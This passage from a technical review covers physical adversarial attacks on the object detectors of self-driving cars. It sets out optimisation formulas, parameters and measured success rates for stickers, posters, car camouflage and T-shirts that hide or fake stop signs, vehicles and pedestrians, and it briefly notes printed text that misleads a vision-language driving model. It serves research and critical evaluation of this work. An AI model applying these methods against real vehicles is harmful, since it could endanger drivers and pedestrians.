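Patches designed to lower only the class probability did little better than noise. They tended to make the detector label the person as some other object, and in one experiment that used both scores, the pattern resembled a teddy bear, which is one of YOLO's classes. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors trained without that class. Their ranking may not apply to stop signs, which look much more alike than people do.

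### Misleading every proposal in Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN classifies each region proposal separately, so Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all the proposals as well as over the simulated views:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x', y')\right] + c \cdot \lVert x' - x_o \rVert^2$$

In this formula, *x′* is the altered sign, *x*ₒ is the original one, *m* is the number of proposals, and *L*ᵢ measures how far the classification of proposal *i* is from the target class *y′*, such as "person". The last term keeps the altered sign similar to a real one.

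Non-maximum suppression, which thins out the proposals, has no useful gradient because it either keeps a box or deletes it. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally to generate new proposals, treated those that survived suppression as fixed, and calculated the gradient only through the second stage. They reported that this approximation was accurate enough to find good patterns.

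The weight *c* sets the balance between strength and visibility. For the sign meant to look like a person, Chen and colleagues tried *c* = 0.005 and *c* = 0.01. In indoor photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, the version with *c* = 0.005 succeeded in 13 cases and the version with *c* = 0.01 in 2. Some of this difference may come from the printing, since they printed the stronger patterns on a photo printer and the weaker ones on a different printer.

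### Making a false object appear

An appearing attack has to raise scores instead of lowering them, and it needs to succeed with only one box. Eykholt and colleagues placed their sticker at random positions in the scene during optimisation. The program first raised the confidence that a box contained any object. Once this passed 0.2, it concentrated on raising the probability that the object was a stop sign. Their version of YOLO v2 kept a box if the product of the two numbers was above 0.1, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 needed a class probability above 50%. Their text describes the method this way, but their printed formula, read literally, would raise the class probability first and stop when the box confidence passed 0.2.

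When several copies of the sticker were on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The result varied with sticker size, surroundings and camera movement. Eykholt and colleagues attributed this to simulating fewer conditions than for the hiding attack, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

### Daedalus and the removal of duplicates

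In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) instead attacked non-maximum suppression, which identifies duplicate boxes only by their overlap. In the invented example, if an attack shrank boxes A, B and C until they no longer overlapped, the detector would report three stop signs.

YOLO v3, the main target, produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image. Wang and colleagues compared three losses, all of which raise the scores so that the boxes pass the confidence threshold. One also lowers the overlap between every pair of boxes directly, which can mean up to 57 million pairs. Another shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart. The simplest only shrinks them:

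$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right]$$

*n* is the number of boxes in the attacked class, *s*ᵢ is the score of box *i*, *w*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are its width and height, and *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image. The simplest loss worked best in a trial on ten images. It took about 22 minutes per image, compared with 40 minutes for the version that compares pairs, and it succeeded more often at high attack strengths.

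YOLO v3 reported 812 boxes on 100 ordinary photographs and 286,469, or almost 2,900 per image, on altered versions of the same photographs. At least 90% of the boxes were false at the lowest attack strength, and the share reached 99.9% at high strength. Mean average precision fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8% at the lowest strengths and to zero at all others. Changing duplicate removal to lower the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them did not help. Discarding very small boxes did not help either, and it would be risky in a car because distant signs also produce small boxes.

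The evidence for a physical version is much weaker. Wang and colleagues optimised posters over video frames of an indoor scene, with random changes of size, angle and position. The largest poster worked at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph covers those 1.6 metres in about an eighth of a second. The pipeline that Shen and colleagues built would process two or three frames in that time, but its tracker needs four detections to start a track. A bigger poster might work from further away, but the published results score the detector alone, so they don't show whether the false boxes would stay in place long enough for a tracker to follow them.

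### What a digital experiment can establish

The box counts for Daedalus, the pedestrian results of Thys and colleagues, and all of Liang and colleagues' results come from digital experiments, in which the researchers changed stored images and gave them directly to the model. Such an experiment can show that the model has a weakness and that an attacker with a certain amount of knowledge can find it. With a suitable control, it can also identify the cause. For instance, the noise patch left 87% of people detected, so the computed patches did not work merely by covering part of the body.

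An attacker's knowledge of the model can greatly affect an attack's success, even when no printing or cameras are involved. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks that altered stored road images to mislead networks that predict a steering angle. With white-box access, four of the five succeeded about 98% of the time on average. In the black-box setting, the average across all the attacks was 4%. These networks are not object detectors, so the exact figures may not apply to detection.

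A digital experiment can't show whether a pattern will still work after it is printed and seen through the camera's optics, or as the car's movement takes it out of view. Eykholt and colleagues noticed in their videos that YOLO v2 often detected the stop sign again when the stickers at its top and bottom began to leave the picture. A poster covering the whole sign did not have this problem. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also notes that attacks that work digitally often fail physically.

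Digital results are more useful for testing a defence. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared several attacks on traffic-sign models digitally, and the strongest was a version of RP2 with several stickers. Printing and photographing the stickers would probably weaken them, so a model's accuracy under the digital attack is a cautious estimate of its accuracy under the physical one. The estimate applies only to the attacks tested, and a stronger one could reduce accuracy further.

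## Outdoor trials with printed road signs

To test whether a computed pattern works on a road, researchers print it, fix it to a sign, film the sign as the camera approaches and run a detector on the video. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2022, mostly with stop signs. At first they disagreed about whether such patterns worked at all.

### The claim that there was no need to worry

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues started the dispute by reporting that altered stop signs stopped fooling the detector as the camera's distance and angle changed. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. For 100 of these, they computed three altered versions meant to fool YOLO, one each with the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and L-BFGS, an optimisation method that usually succeeds with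 smaller changes. They cut out the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A sheet of A4 is much smaller than a stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres from a full-size sign.

The table gives the share of prints that YOLO detected as stop signs.

| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
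| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative and L-BFGS patterns roughly halved detections at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered prints about as often as the unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues then printed signs on large posters, attached them to a real stop sign one at a time, and drove towards it several times in a Lincoln MKZ with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO ran in the car at two frames a second and rarely misread an altered sign. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They attributed the two misreadings to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors, and reasoned that a car could recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They concluded that there might be no need to worry in many real circumstances, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title makes.

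The patterns may have failed because Lu and colleagues computed each one from a single photograph, without averaging over views. The trial therefore shows that a pattern made for one view tends to stop working when the view changes, but not that a pattern made for many views would fail too. Their loss also included parts of YOLO's output that don't determine whether it reports a stop sign, such as the coordinates of the boxes, and they called it "not an ideal method of attack". In the A4 test, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to remove.

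One attack that Lu and colleagues tested worked better from further away. For the other 30 photographs, they computed patterns against a traffic-sign classifier and then showed the prints to YOLO. The fast gradient sign pattern lowered detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. With only 30 prints, the drop at 1.5 metres is from about nine detections to two, which is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues thought the camera could still capture these patterns from a distance because they were coarser. Eykholt and colleagues later found the same advantage when they switched to smoother patterns.

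Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could construct a pattern that works from most distances and angles. In October 2017, they found that another group's altered signs, made to fool classifiers, did not fool detectors. That group replied in December.

### The same sceptics fool a detector

*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) claimed that printed signs and stickers could fool YOLO, but its evidence was weak. Chen and colleagues objected that the note did not reveal the algorithm and that its only demonstration was a short-range indoor video.

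In the same month, three of the original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported a success of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed one pattern for many views at once. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each video and marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame, so that the program could fit the same pattern to the sign's position and angle and adjust the pattern's brightness. They used 12 of the videos to compute the pattern and the rest to test it.

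The researchers designed three patterns to hide a stop sign from the Faster R-CNN detector. In digital tests, each pattern hid the sign in at least 90% of frames. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real 30-inch stop sign and filmed it while driving past, with an ordinary 20-inch sign nearby for comparison.

| Pattern | Frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign | Frames in which it detected the ordinary sign |
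|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly worked. Since the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to detect, the comparison probably understates the effect.

The effect depended heavily on the background and even more on distance. Faster R-CNN detected the third sign in 13 of 77 frames (17%) against trees and in 65 of 132 (49%) against sky. In the frames shot from furthest away, it detected the altered sign 16% of the time and the ordinary one 56% of the time. In the nearest frames, it detected the altered sign in 56 of 69 (81%) and the ordinary one in 63 of 69 (91%). A car using this detector would probably still have detected the altered sign, but later than the ordinary one.

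Lu and colleagues suggested that poor contrast with the trees might explain part of their success. Chen and colleagues wrote that even a person would have found the sign hard to see. Lu's group also tried confining the pattern to one region of the sign, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally. They now accepted that patterns could fool detectors, but argued that because the changes had to be so large, the way a detector finds its own bounding boxes was a kind of natural defence.

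### Stickers and posters in 2018

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published the version of RP2 described above, which was the method behind the December note. They tested a full-sized poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for the top and bottom of a real sign. Each video lasted several seconds, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ending once it had left the picture. The table gives the frames in which the detector missed the sign.

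| Detector and pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The patterns were computed on YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN rows show how well they transferred. The disagreement about stickers is also smaller than it looks, because Lu's group had failed to fool Faster R-CNN with a pattern on part of the sign, and Eykholt's stickers mostly failed against it outdoors too. Even the 18.9% may overstate the attack's success, because this version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%. If it recognised the sign with 70% confidence, the frame counted as a success for the attacker.

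The YOLO v2 results answer the argument about majority voting, since the detector missed the sign in most frames, but they do so only for the last nine metres. In the pipeline described at the start, a car travelling at 30 mph should begin braking about 26 metres from the sign, so the decision to brake should come before these videos begin. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work. They also gave no figures for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, although YOLO v2 would probably have missed few stop signs at that range.

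The researchers found that the patterns failed in poor light, from far away and at sharp angles. In these conditions the camera captured the sign's shape, general colour and lettering but not the details of the pattern. The researchers proposed changing the sign's apparent shape by attaching pieces to its outer edge, but did not test the idea.

Chen and colleagues ran the first convincing test from a moving car, using their *ShapeShifter* patterns. In the indoor photographs described above, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the sign meant to be detected as a person had succeeded in 13 of 15 positions, and an untargeted pattern had succeeded in 11.

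For the outdoor test, Chen and colleagues put each altered sign next to a real one in a parking lot. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph, filming with a phone on the windscreen. They counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%, a much stricter test for the attacker than the 80% above.

| Pattern | Frames | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as something else | Nothing reported |
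|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos. This is the best control in any of these trials. Both signs were in the same light and at the same distance from the same camera, so bad visibility can't explain why the detector missed the altered one.

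Oddly, the patterns did better on the drive than indoors. The untargeted sign, for example, failed indoors from 25 feet straight ahead, where Faster R-CNN recognised it as a stop sign with 91% confidence. Outdoors, the detector never recognised it at any distance. The lighting, camera and background all differed, and Chen and colleagues did not separate their effects. They reported one video for each pattern from a single place, so the 1,217 frames amount to three trials. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so even a thousand from one approach are weak evidence of what would happen at another junction.

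The method was also less general than the drive suggests. Six of seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign. The patterns were conspicuous too, and Chen and colleagues admitted that a person would probably notice them, though without mistaking the sign for something else.

### Longer distances and realistic backgrounds

In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018, final version 2019), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tried to extend the range of these attacks. They attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN with stickers that covered 20 to 25% of a real stop sign, and printed 60-centimetre posters for the appearing attack. They filmed with two phone models at distances of 5 to 25 metres, from straight ahead and from angles of 30, 45 and 60 degrees, on a sunny day and a cloudy day.

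Zhao and colleagues' first addition to the method was realistic scenery. Earlier programs pasted the sign into largely random backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues suspected that detectors learn what normally surrounds a stop sign, so they collected street scenes with an image search and placed the altered sign where a real one would stand, at a fitting size and angle. With the sign viewed from straight ahead, this raised the hiding attack's average success rate from 31% to 53% of frames against YOLO v3, and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN.

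In a separate outdoor test, the hiding attack fooled YOLO v3 in 53% of frames when the sign was mounted on a pole and 76.6% when it was not. Lu and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that seeing a sign's surroundings would make a detector harder to fool, and this result suggests they were right. It also means that trials with a bare sign, or with a sign indoors, can overstate the danger. The 92.4% reported in the paper's abstract is an indoor result for YOLO v3, and the corresponding outdoor figure is 53%.

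The second addition disrupted the network's hidden layers, the stages before the final output that compute the features used to recognise a sign. The program favoured patterns that made these features differ from those of an ordinary stop sign. This raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60%, a modest gain compared with the effect of the scenery.

The hiding attack worked better from far away and from the side. Averaged over distance, it succeeded in 60% of frames from straight ahead and 83% at 60 degrees. Averaged over angle, it succeeded in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 89% at 20 to 25 metres. The detector's ordinary weakness explains part of this, since YOLO v3 missed the unaltered sign in 28% of frames at 60 degrees and more than 20 metres. But across all distances at 60 degrees, it missed the unaltered sign in only about 9% of frames, so the pattern must account for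 most of the 83%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on roads, using a phone mounted inside a car that started 25 metres from the sign. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Left turn at a crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

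Speed made little difference to the hiding attack. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 72% at 30 km/h (19 mph), but the rate at the crossroads was 60%. All of these drives took place on one sunny day, and 30 km/h is a low speed.

The stickers could look like graffiti or small advertisements. A reddish sticker that matched the sign fooled the detectors in only about 30% of frames outdoors, while the other styles succeeded in more than half against YOLO v3 and in nearly 80% or more against Faster R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues thought the red sticker did worse because it was too similar to the sign.

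### Making one pattern work near and far

A sign covers about 25 times as much of the image at 5 metres as it does at 25 metres, and a pattern that works at one size may be useless at the other. Zhao and colleagues solved this problem for the appearing attack by nesting one pattern inside another.

Zhao and colleagues' solution exploits the three grids of different fineness that YOLO v3 uses to search an image for large, medium and small objects. YOLO v3 reports an object if any of the three searches finds one. They judged the search for small objects the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels, so they designed the poster to target that search at every distance. From far away, the whole poster looks like a small object, but up close only its central part is small enough for that search.

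The program checks how large the poster appears in each simulated view. If it appears smaller than a chosen size, the program adjusts the whole poster. If it appears larger, the program adjusts only the centre. After many rounds, the centre looks like a small stop sign from nearby, and the whole poster looks like a stop sign from a distance. The centre is also part of the pattern seen from a distance, so the two patterns must not spoil each other.

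On a cloudy day the poster produced a false stop sign in more than 80% of frames from straight ahead, at distances up to 25 metres. On a sunny day the success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues blamed on reflections from the poster. The hiding attack, by contrast, grew stronger with distance. A detector has less visual information about a distant sign, which makes a real sign easier to hide and a false one harder to create.

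In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022; not the group that developed tracker hijacking) accounted for distance by controlling the mix of sign sizes during optimisation. Tiny signs in the simulated scenes made it hard for the program to find a useful direction for its next step, but leaving them out would have weakened the pattern at long range. The researchers therefore set the sign's width to between 1% and 10% of the image's width in 20% of the scenes, and between 10% and 50% in the rest. They also added blur to imitate a shaking camera and reduced the resolution to imitate distance.

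In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia and colleagues attacked YOLO v5 with printed patterns that hid signs, made false ones appear or changed how signs were classified. They tested the prints outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, in sunny and cloudy weather and at night. They recorded more than 1,000 clips with over 100,000 frames, by far the largest set among these studies. They criticised *Natural AE*, an earlier attack by Xue and colleagues, because it works only within 5 metres, which leaves less than half a second to affect a moving car.

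Jia and colleagues also drove a new, unnamed 2021-model car towards their signs. They report that a hiding attack and an untargeted altering attack both fooled its sign-recognition system. They had no access to the car's software, so they used patterns computed on their own detector. If the result holds generally, it is more important than any of the frame counts above, because it involves a system that a manufacturer had sold. But they tested only one car, and its maker can't check the claim or compare the car with other models while its identity is unknown. A later section covers subsequent tests on named models.

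### What carries over to other roads

By 2019, trials had shown that printed patterns computed for many views can make a detector miss a stop sign in most frames, even when a phone camera films the sign in daylight during a slow approach. Lu and colleagues were right that patterns made for a single view fail and that the surroundings help the detector, but an attacker could overcome both obstacles.

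It is much less certain that a car would drive through the junction, partly because of where the trials began. The table compares the trials by distance, speed and use of an unaltered sign as a control.

| Trial | Furthest distance | Vehicle speed | Unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 9 m | No vehicle test | No figures given |
| Chen and colleagues | About 61 m | 5–15 mph | In the same video |
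| Zhao and colleagues, road test | 25 m | 4 and 19 mph | Filmed separately |

By the earlier calculation, if a car travelling at 30 mph is already tracking the sign, an attack has to start working roughly 53 metres away. Only Chen and colleagues filmed from that far away, and they drove at 15 mph or less. Their car took about 17 seconds to reach the person sign. At 30 mph the same approach would take under five seconds, and the camera would capture fewer frames with more motion blur. This could make both the pattern and the detector less effective, so it isn't clear whether the higher speed would help or hinder the attack.

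The success rates also can't be ranked, because each group chose its own detector, camera and confidence threshold. All the groups used detectors already trained on general photographs, except Jia and colleagues, who trained theirs on traffic signs. Chen and colleagues doubted that a real car would use a detector trained to recognise sports balls. A detector trained only on road scenes may have different weaknesses.

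The trials covered very few places. Chen's group used one parking lot, and Zhao's road test used a straight road and a crossroads. Jia's group also filmed at night, but the other trials took place in ordinary daylight, and none of the results above come from rain or snow. Nearly all of the results concern the American stop sign, which has a unique shape and a large area of plain red. Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in a number, so it might be easier to make a car misread one but harder to stop the car from detecting it.

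In each successful trial, the people who designed the attack also ran the test. This is normal for a new method, but it gives them many chances to choose a favorable print, site or video without meaning to mislead anyone. Shen and colleagues, who ran the only independent check mentioned so far, could not match the success rates that Zhao and colleagues had published. Later studies, including *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), examined what the whole vehicle does instead of counting frames. A later section covers their simulated drives.

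### Newer signs and newer targets

Researchers still study printed signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, to the appearing attack. Zhao and colleagues made their posters by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. An image generator could in principle produce false signs that look more like ordinary pictures and so attract less attention at the roadside.

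The CHAI study also changed the target, using printed text to mislead a vision-language driving model, which takes in camera images together with language and can read words in the scene. A stop-sign sticker works by pushing a detector's score below a threshold, but text on a sign can affect a vision-language model through its meaning, even if the model has identified every object correctly. Surroundings that help protect detectors, such as the pole under the sign, may be of little use here, because the attack doesn't require the model to misidentify the sign. For the same reason, the frame counts of 2017 to 2022 can't be used to estimate how often such text would work.

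## Patterns on vehicles and pedestrians

A stop sign is convenient to attack because it is flat and rigid, faces the approaching driver, and has the same shape as every other stop sign. A car's curved panels bend the pattern and reflect the sky, and a camera in front of the bonnet can't see a patch on the driver's door. The windows, lights and tyres also help a detector recognise the car, and an attacker can't cover them if someone has to drive it. A pattern on a pedestrian's clothes wrinkles with every step, and an arm or a bag can hide half of it.

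Most researchers dealt with changes in viewing angle by covering the whole car with a pattern. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a small block of colours, enlarged and repeated over the entire body apart from the windows and tyres, so that several copies are visible from any side. Heavy blurring of the pattern weakened the attack.

### A clone network in place of the simulator

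To optimise a camouflage for every angle, the attacker has to know how the car would look with each candidate pattern, from each side and in different light. Repainting a real car thousands of times is impractical, so researchers used 3D video game engines. A standard game engine isn't differentiable, so the attacker can't backpropagate through it to compute how changes to the paint would affect the detector's score.

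Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, got round this by training a second network, the clone, to imitate the game engine and the detector together. Let *R*(*c*, *b*) be the rendered image of a car with camouflage *c* in scene *b*, and let *D* be the detector's score for that car. The attacker wants the camouflage with the lowest average score, but can't calculate a gradient through *R*. The clone *g* learns to predict the score directly, and the attacker minimises the prediction instead:

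$$g(c, b) \approx D(R(c, b)), \qquad \min_c\; \mathbb{E}_b\big[g(c, b)\big]$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the procedure as a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Put a set of patterns on the virtual car, render it from many camera positions and record the detector's scores.
2. Train the clone to predict the score from the pattern and the scene.
3. Follow the clone's gradient to a pattern with a lower predicted score.
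4. Test this pattern on the actual detector in the simulator, add the result to the clone's training data and return to step 2.

The repeated tests are necessary because the clone's predictions may be wrong for patterns unlike those it was trained on. The attacker needs the detector's scores but not its weights.

According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Zhang and colleagues used Unreal Engine 4 to test a car camouflage pattern against Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN) and YOLO v3. They reported that the camouflage hid the car in many test cases and still worked with other environments, vehicles and detectors. In one rendered image, the detector labelled the car a cake. The experiments were simulated, so they don't show how the pattern would look on real paintwork.

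*CCA* (2020), short for contextual camouflage attack, used a similar virtual setting, modelled on a real city centre. It placed a 2015 Toyota Camry at 36 points along the roads and recorded it from 20 camera orientations at each. The camouflage had a resolution of only 16 by 16. The study computed the pattern using half of the locations and tested it on the 360 views from the other half. This guards against a pattern that works only in front of one building, though all the tests used the same virtual city and car model.

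### Gradients through the renderer

A more direct solution is a differentiable renderer, which supplies the missing gradient. If *I* is the rendered image and *L* is the attack loss, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial c}$$

The first factor comes from the detector, provided the attacker has its weights, and the second comes from the renderer. In an ordinary renderer, when an object's edge moves slightly, a pixel switches abruptly from the car to the background, which gives no useful gradient. Differentiable renderers make this change gradual.

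In *MeshAdv* (2019), Xiao and colleagues mainly changed an object's shape by moving the corner points of the mesh of small triangles that represents its surface. This avoids the conspicuous colours of camouflage, but an attacker would have to manufacture the altered object.

*TACO* (2024) computed a camouflage in Unreal Engine 5 to hide one model of truck from YOLO v8, and it describes a differentiable pipeline as essential. *CAMOU* is a counterexample because it used the gradient of a clone instead, although that gradient is only an estimate.

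Differentiable renderers also had weaknesses. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) criticized existing methods for often failing to reproduce the effects of the surroundings or fit the texture precisely to the car, and for neglecting the weather. They designed a new renderer to correct this. According to Yan and Yin, the 2022 attack *DTA* uses a network that learns how rendering changes an object's appearance. This is a more limited use of the clone idea, because the network imitates only the renderer and the attacker can still use the actual detector.

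In *SADA* (2020), Hamdi and colleagues searched for scene settings, such as the camera angle and lighting, at which a model fails without any change to the car's surface. This is probably more useful to an engineer looking for weak spots than to an attacker, who can't choose where the victim's camera will be. *Dual Attention Suppression* (2021) uses a pattern that aims to draw the network's attention away from the car, so that the parts of the image that most influence its decision lie elsewhere. The pattern also resembles a familiar picture so that people notice it less.

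### One camouflage for every person or car

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) sought a single pattern that would work on every object of a class. They computed it using 200 images of people. They randomly altered the whole image to imitate different light and camera positions, and randomly stretched, cropped and tilted the pattern alone to imitate how a body would deform it.

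Their target was Faster R-CNN, with full access to its weights. Chen and colleagues had attacked only the second stage of this detector in *ShapeShifter*, but Huang and colleagues attacked both stages:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{rpn}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}}\big] + \text{TV}(\delta)$$

The term *L*<sub>rpn</sub> lowers the scores of the region proposals and distorts their shapes. *L*<sub>cls</sub> makes the second stage assign the wrong class, and *L*<sub>reg</sub> spoils its corrections to the boxes. The program used only *L*<sub>rpn</sub> for the first 100 rounds and added the other two terms once few good proposals remained. A separate rule kept the pattern close to an ordinary picture so it could pass as decoration.

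Huang and colleagues built 20 virtual test scenes, half of them indoors, each with 18 cameras and three light levels. This gave 1,080 images for each way of dressing the figure. They then stuck the same patterns on volunteers and photographed them. The table shows how often one version of Faster R-CNN still detected a person with at least 50% confidence.

| Appearance | Standing, rendered | Standing, real | Sitting, rendered | Sitting, real |
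|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added patterns | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ordinary pictures as patterns | 96% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Computed patterns on 3 areas | 39% | 67% | 70% | 76% |
| Computed patterns on 7 areas | 37% | 59% | 74% | 54% |
| Computed patterns on 8 areas | 7% | 17% | 46% | 22% |

The row for ordinary pictures is a control, and it rules out the explanation that any strange clothing confuses the detector. The best result required patterns on eight areas of clothing and accessories, far more than a printed shirt would cover.

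Huang and colleagues concluded that their virtual scenes were suitable for studying physical attacks because virtual and physical results followed similar trends. The trends matched for lighting, with the attack generally weaker in the dark, and in most cases for the number of patterns, but they differed for posture. In the simulator, sitting was the hardest posture to attack, which Huang and colleagues explained by saying that it hides parts of the pattern. Among the volunteers, sitting was only slightly harder than standing, and raised hands were the hardest, with 35% still detected. The simulator results showed that the attack could work but did not reliably predict how well it would work on a given posture.

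Rendering allowed comparisons that would be very hard to make with real people, because the figure, camera and light stayed exactly the same while only the pattern changed. Faster R-CNN detected 7% of the standing figures under the full attack. It detected 66% when Huang and colleagues left out the stretching and tilting, and 18% when they attacked only the classification in the second stage. Simulating the deformation of the pattern therefore mattered more than attacking both stages.

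In videos of volunteers walking towards the camera and changing posture, the detector found the person in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%). Motion blur made the patterns less effective.

The patterns' effect varied between detectors. The version of Faster R-CNN used in the optimisation detected a rendered walking figure with eight patterns in only 4% of images. Another version, with a different network for extracting features, detected it in 78% of images, and YOLO v3 in 69%. Both detected nearly every figure without the patterns.

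### From toy cars to full-size ones

Covering a real car in printed film is expensive, so some groups used small models. *Dual Attention Suppression* tested its printed pattern on a toy car. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021) suggests 3D-printing the whole object or pasting a printed texture onto an existing one. A toy car is a better test than a rendered image in that it involves a real printer, real light and a real camera. But the camera is usually close to the toy, which may lack the glossy paint, large windows and road surroundings of a real car, so success on a toy is weak evidence that a pattern would work on a full-size vehicle 30 metres ahead.

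Huang and colleagues put camouflage patterns on full-size cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. They took 120 photographs in five environments from 8 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side, and recorded video from the same angles. Their detector recognised the unaltered cars every time. With the camouflage, it recognised a car in 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%), and it often reported a bird instead.

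The effect on real vehicles is large, but the test covered only short distances and a quarter of the full circle of viewing angles. It doesn't show whether the detector would have recognised the camouflaged cars from 26 metres, the distance at which a car travelling at 30 mph should begin braking. In tests with people, Huang and colleagues found that patterns were less effective at greater distances and sharper angles, so the effect on vehicles may well be weaker further away.

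A car camouflaged all over with a bright mosaic to fool a detector is easy for people to notice. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-way conflict between fooling the model, avoiding human attention and working in changing conditions. Attacks usually give up some of one to gain more of another.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tries to improve on this with image generation. It first takes a visual style that fits the scene from a reference region. The first round of training, which uses no detector, teaches ControlNet, an add-on that controls the layout of a generated image, to apply this style to the car while keeping the car's shape and the background intact. The second round uses white-box access to a detector to make the car harder to detect, and penalises colour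 changes that would spoil the match. Earlier methods mostly worked in the opposite order, starting with a pattern that fooled the detector and then trying to make it presentable. Because the camouflage is matched to its surroundings, the car may stand out again when it drives elsewhere.

### Clothing that wrinkles

Thys and colleagues hid people from YOLO v2 with a patch on cardboard. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed that such a patch mostly fails on a T-shirt, and traced much of the failure to wrinkles. The usual simulations turn, resize and tilt a pattern as if it were a flat sheet, but cloth also bends differently at each point.

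They measured this bending by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people who wore it while moving. Software located up to 128 corners of the checkerboard in each frame, and a program matched them between frames. The researchers then fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth function that describes how far each point of the print has moved. For a point *p* with coordinates (φ, ψ), the displacement in one direction is

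$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch and tilt the print as a flat sheet. The sum adds local bending around the *n* checkerboard corners *p̂*ᵢ. The program calculates *a* and *c* from the observed movement of the corners, separately for horizontal and vertical displacement. During optimisation, it applies these measured wrinkles to the pattern, along with the usual changes in size, angle and brightness.

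Xu and colleagues also replaced the non-printability penalty with a formula that predicts how each colour will print. To fit it, they printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt and compared them with the originals. The program could then optimise the printed appearance directly, with no penalty weight to choose.

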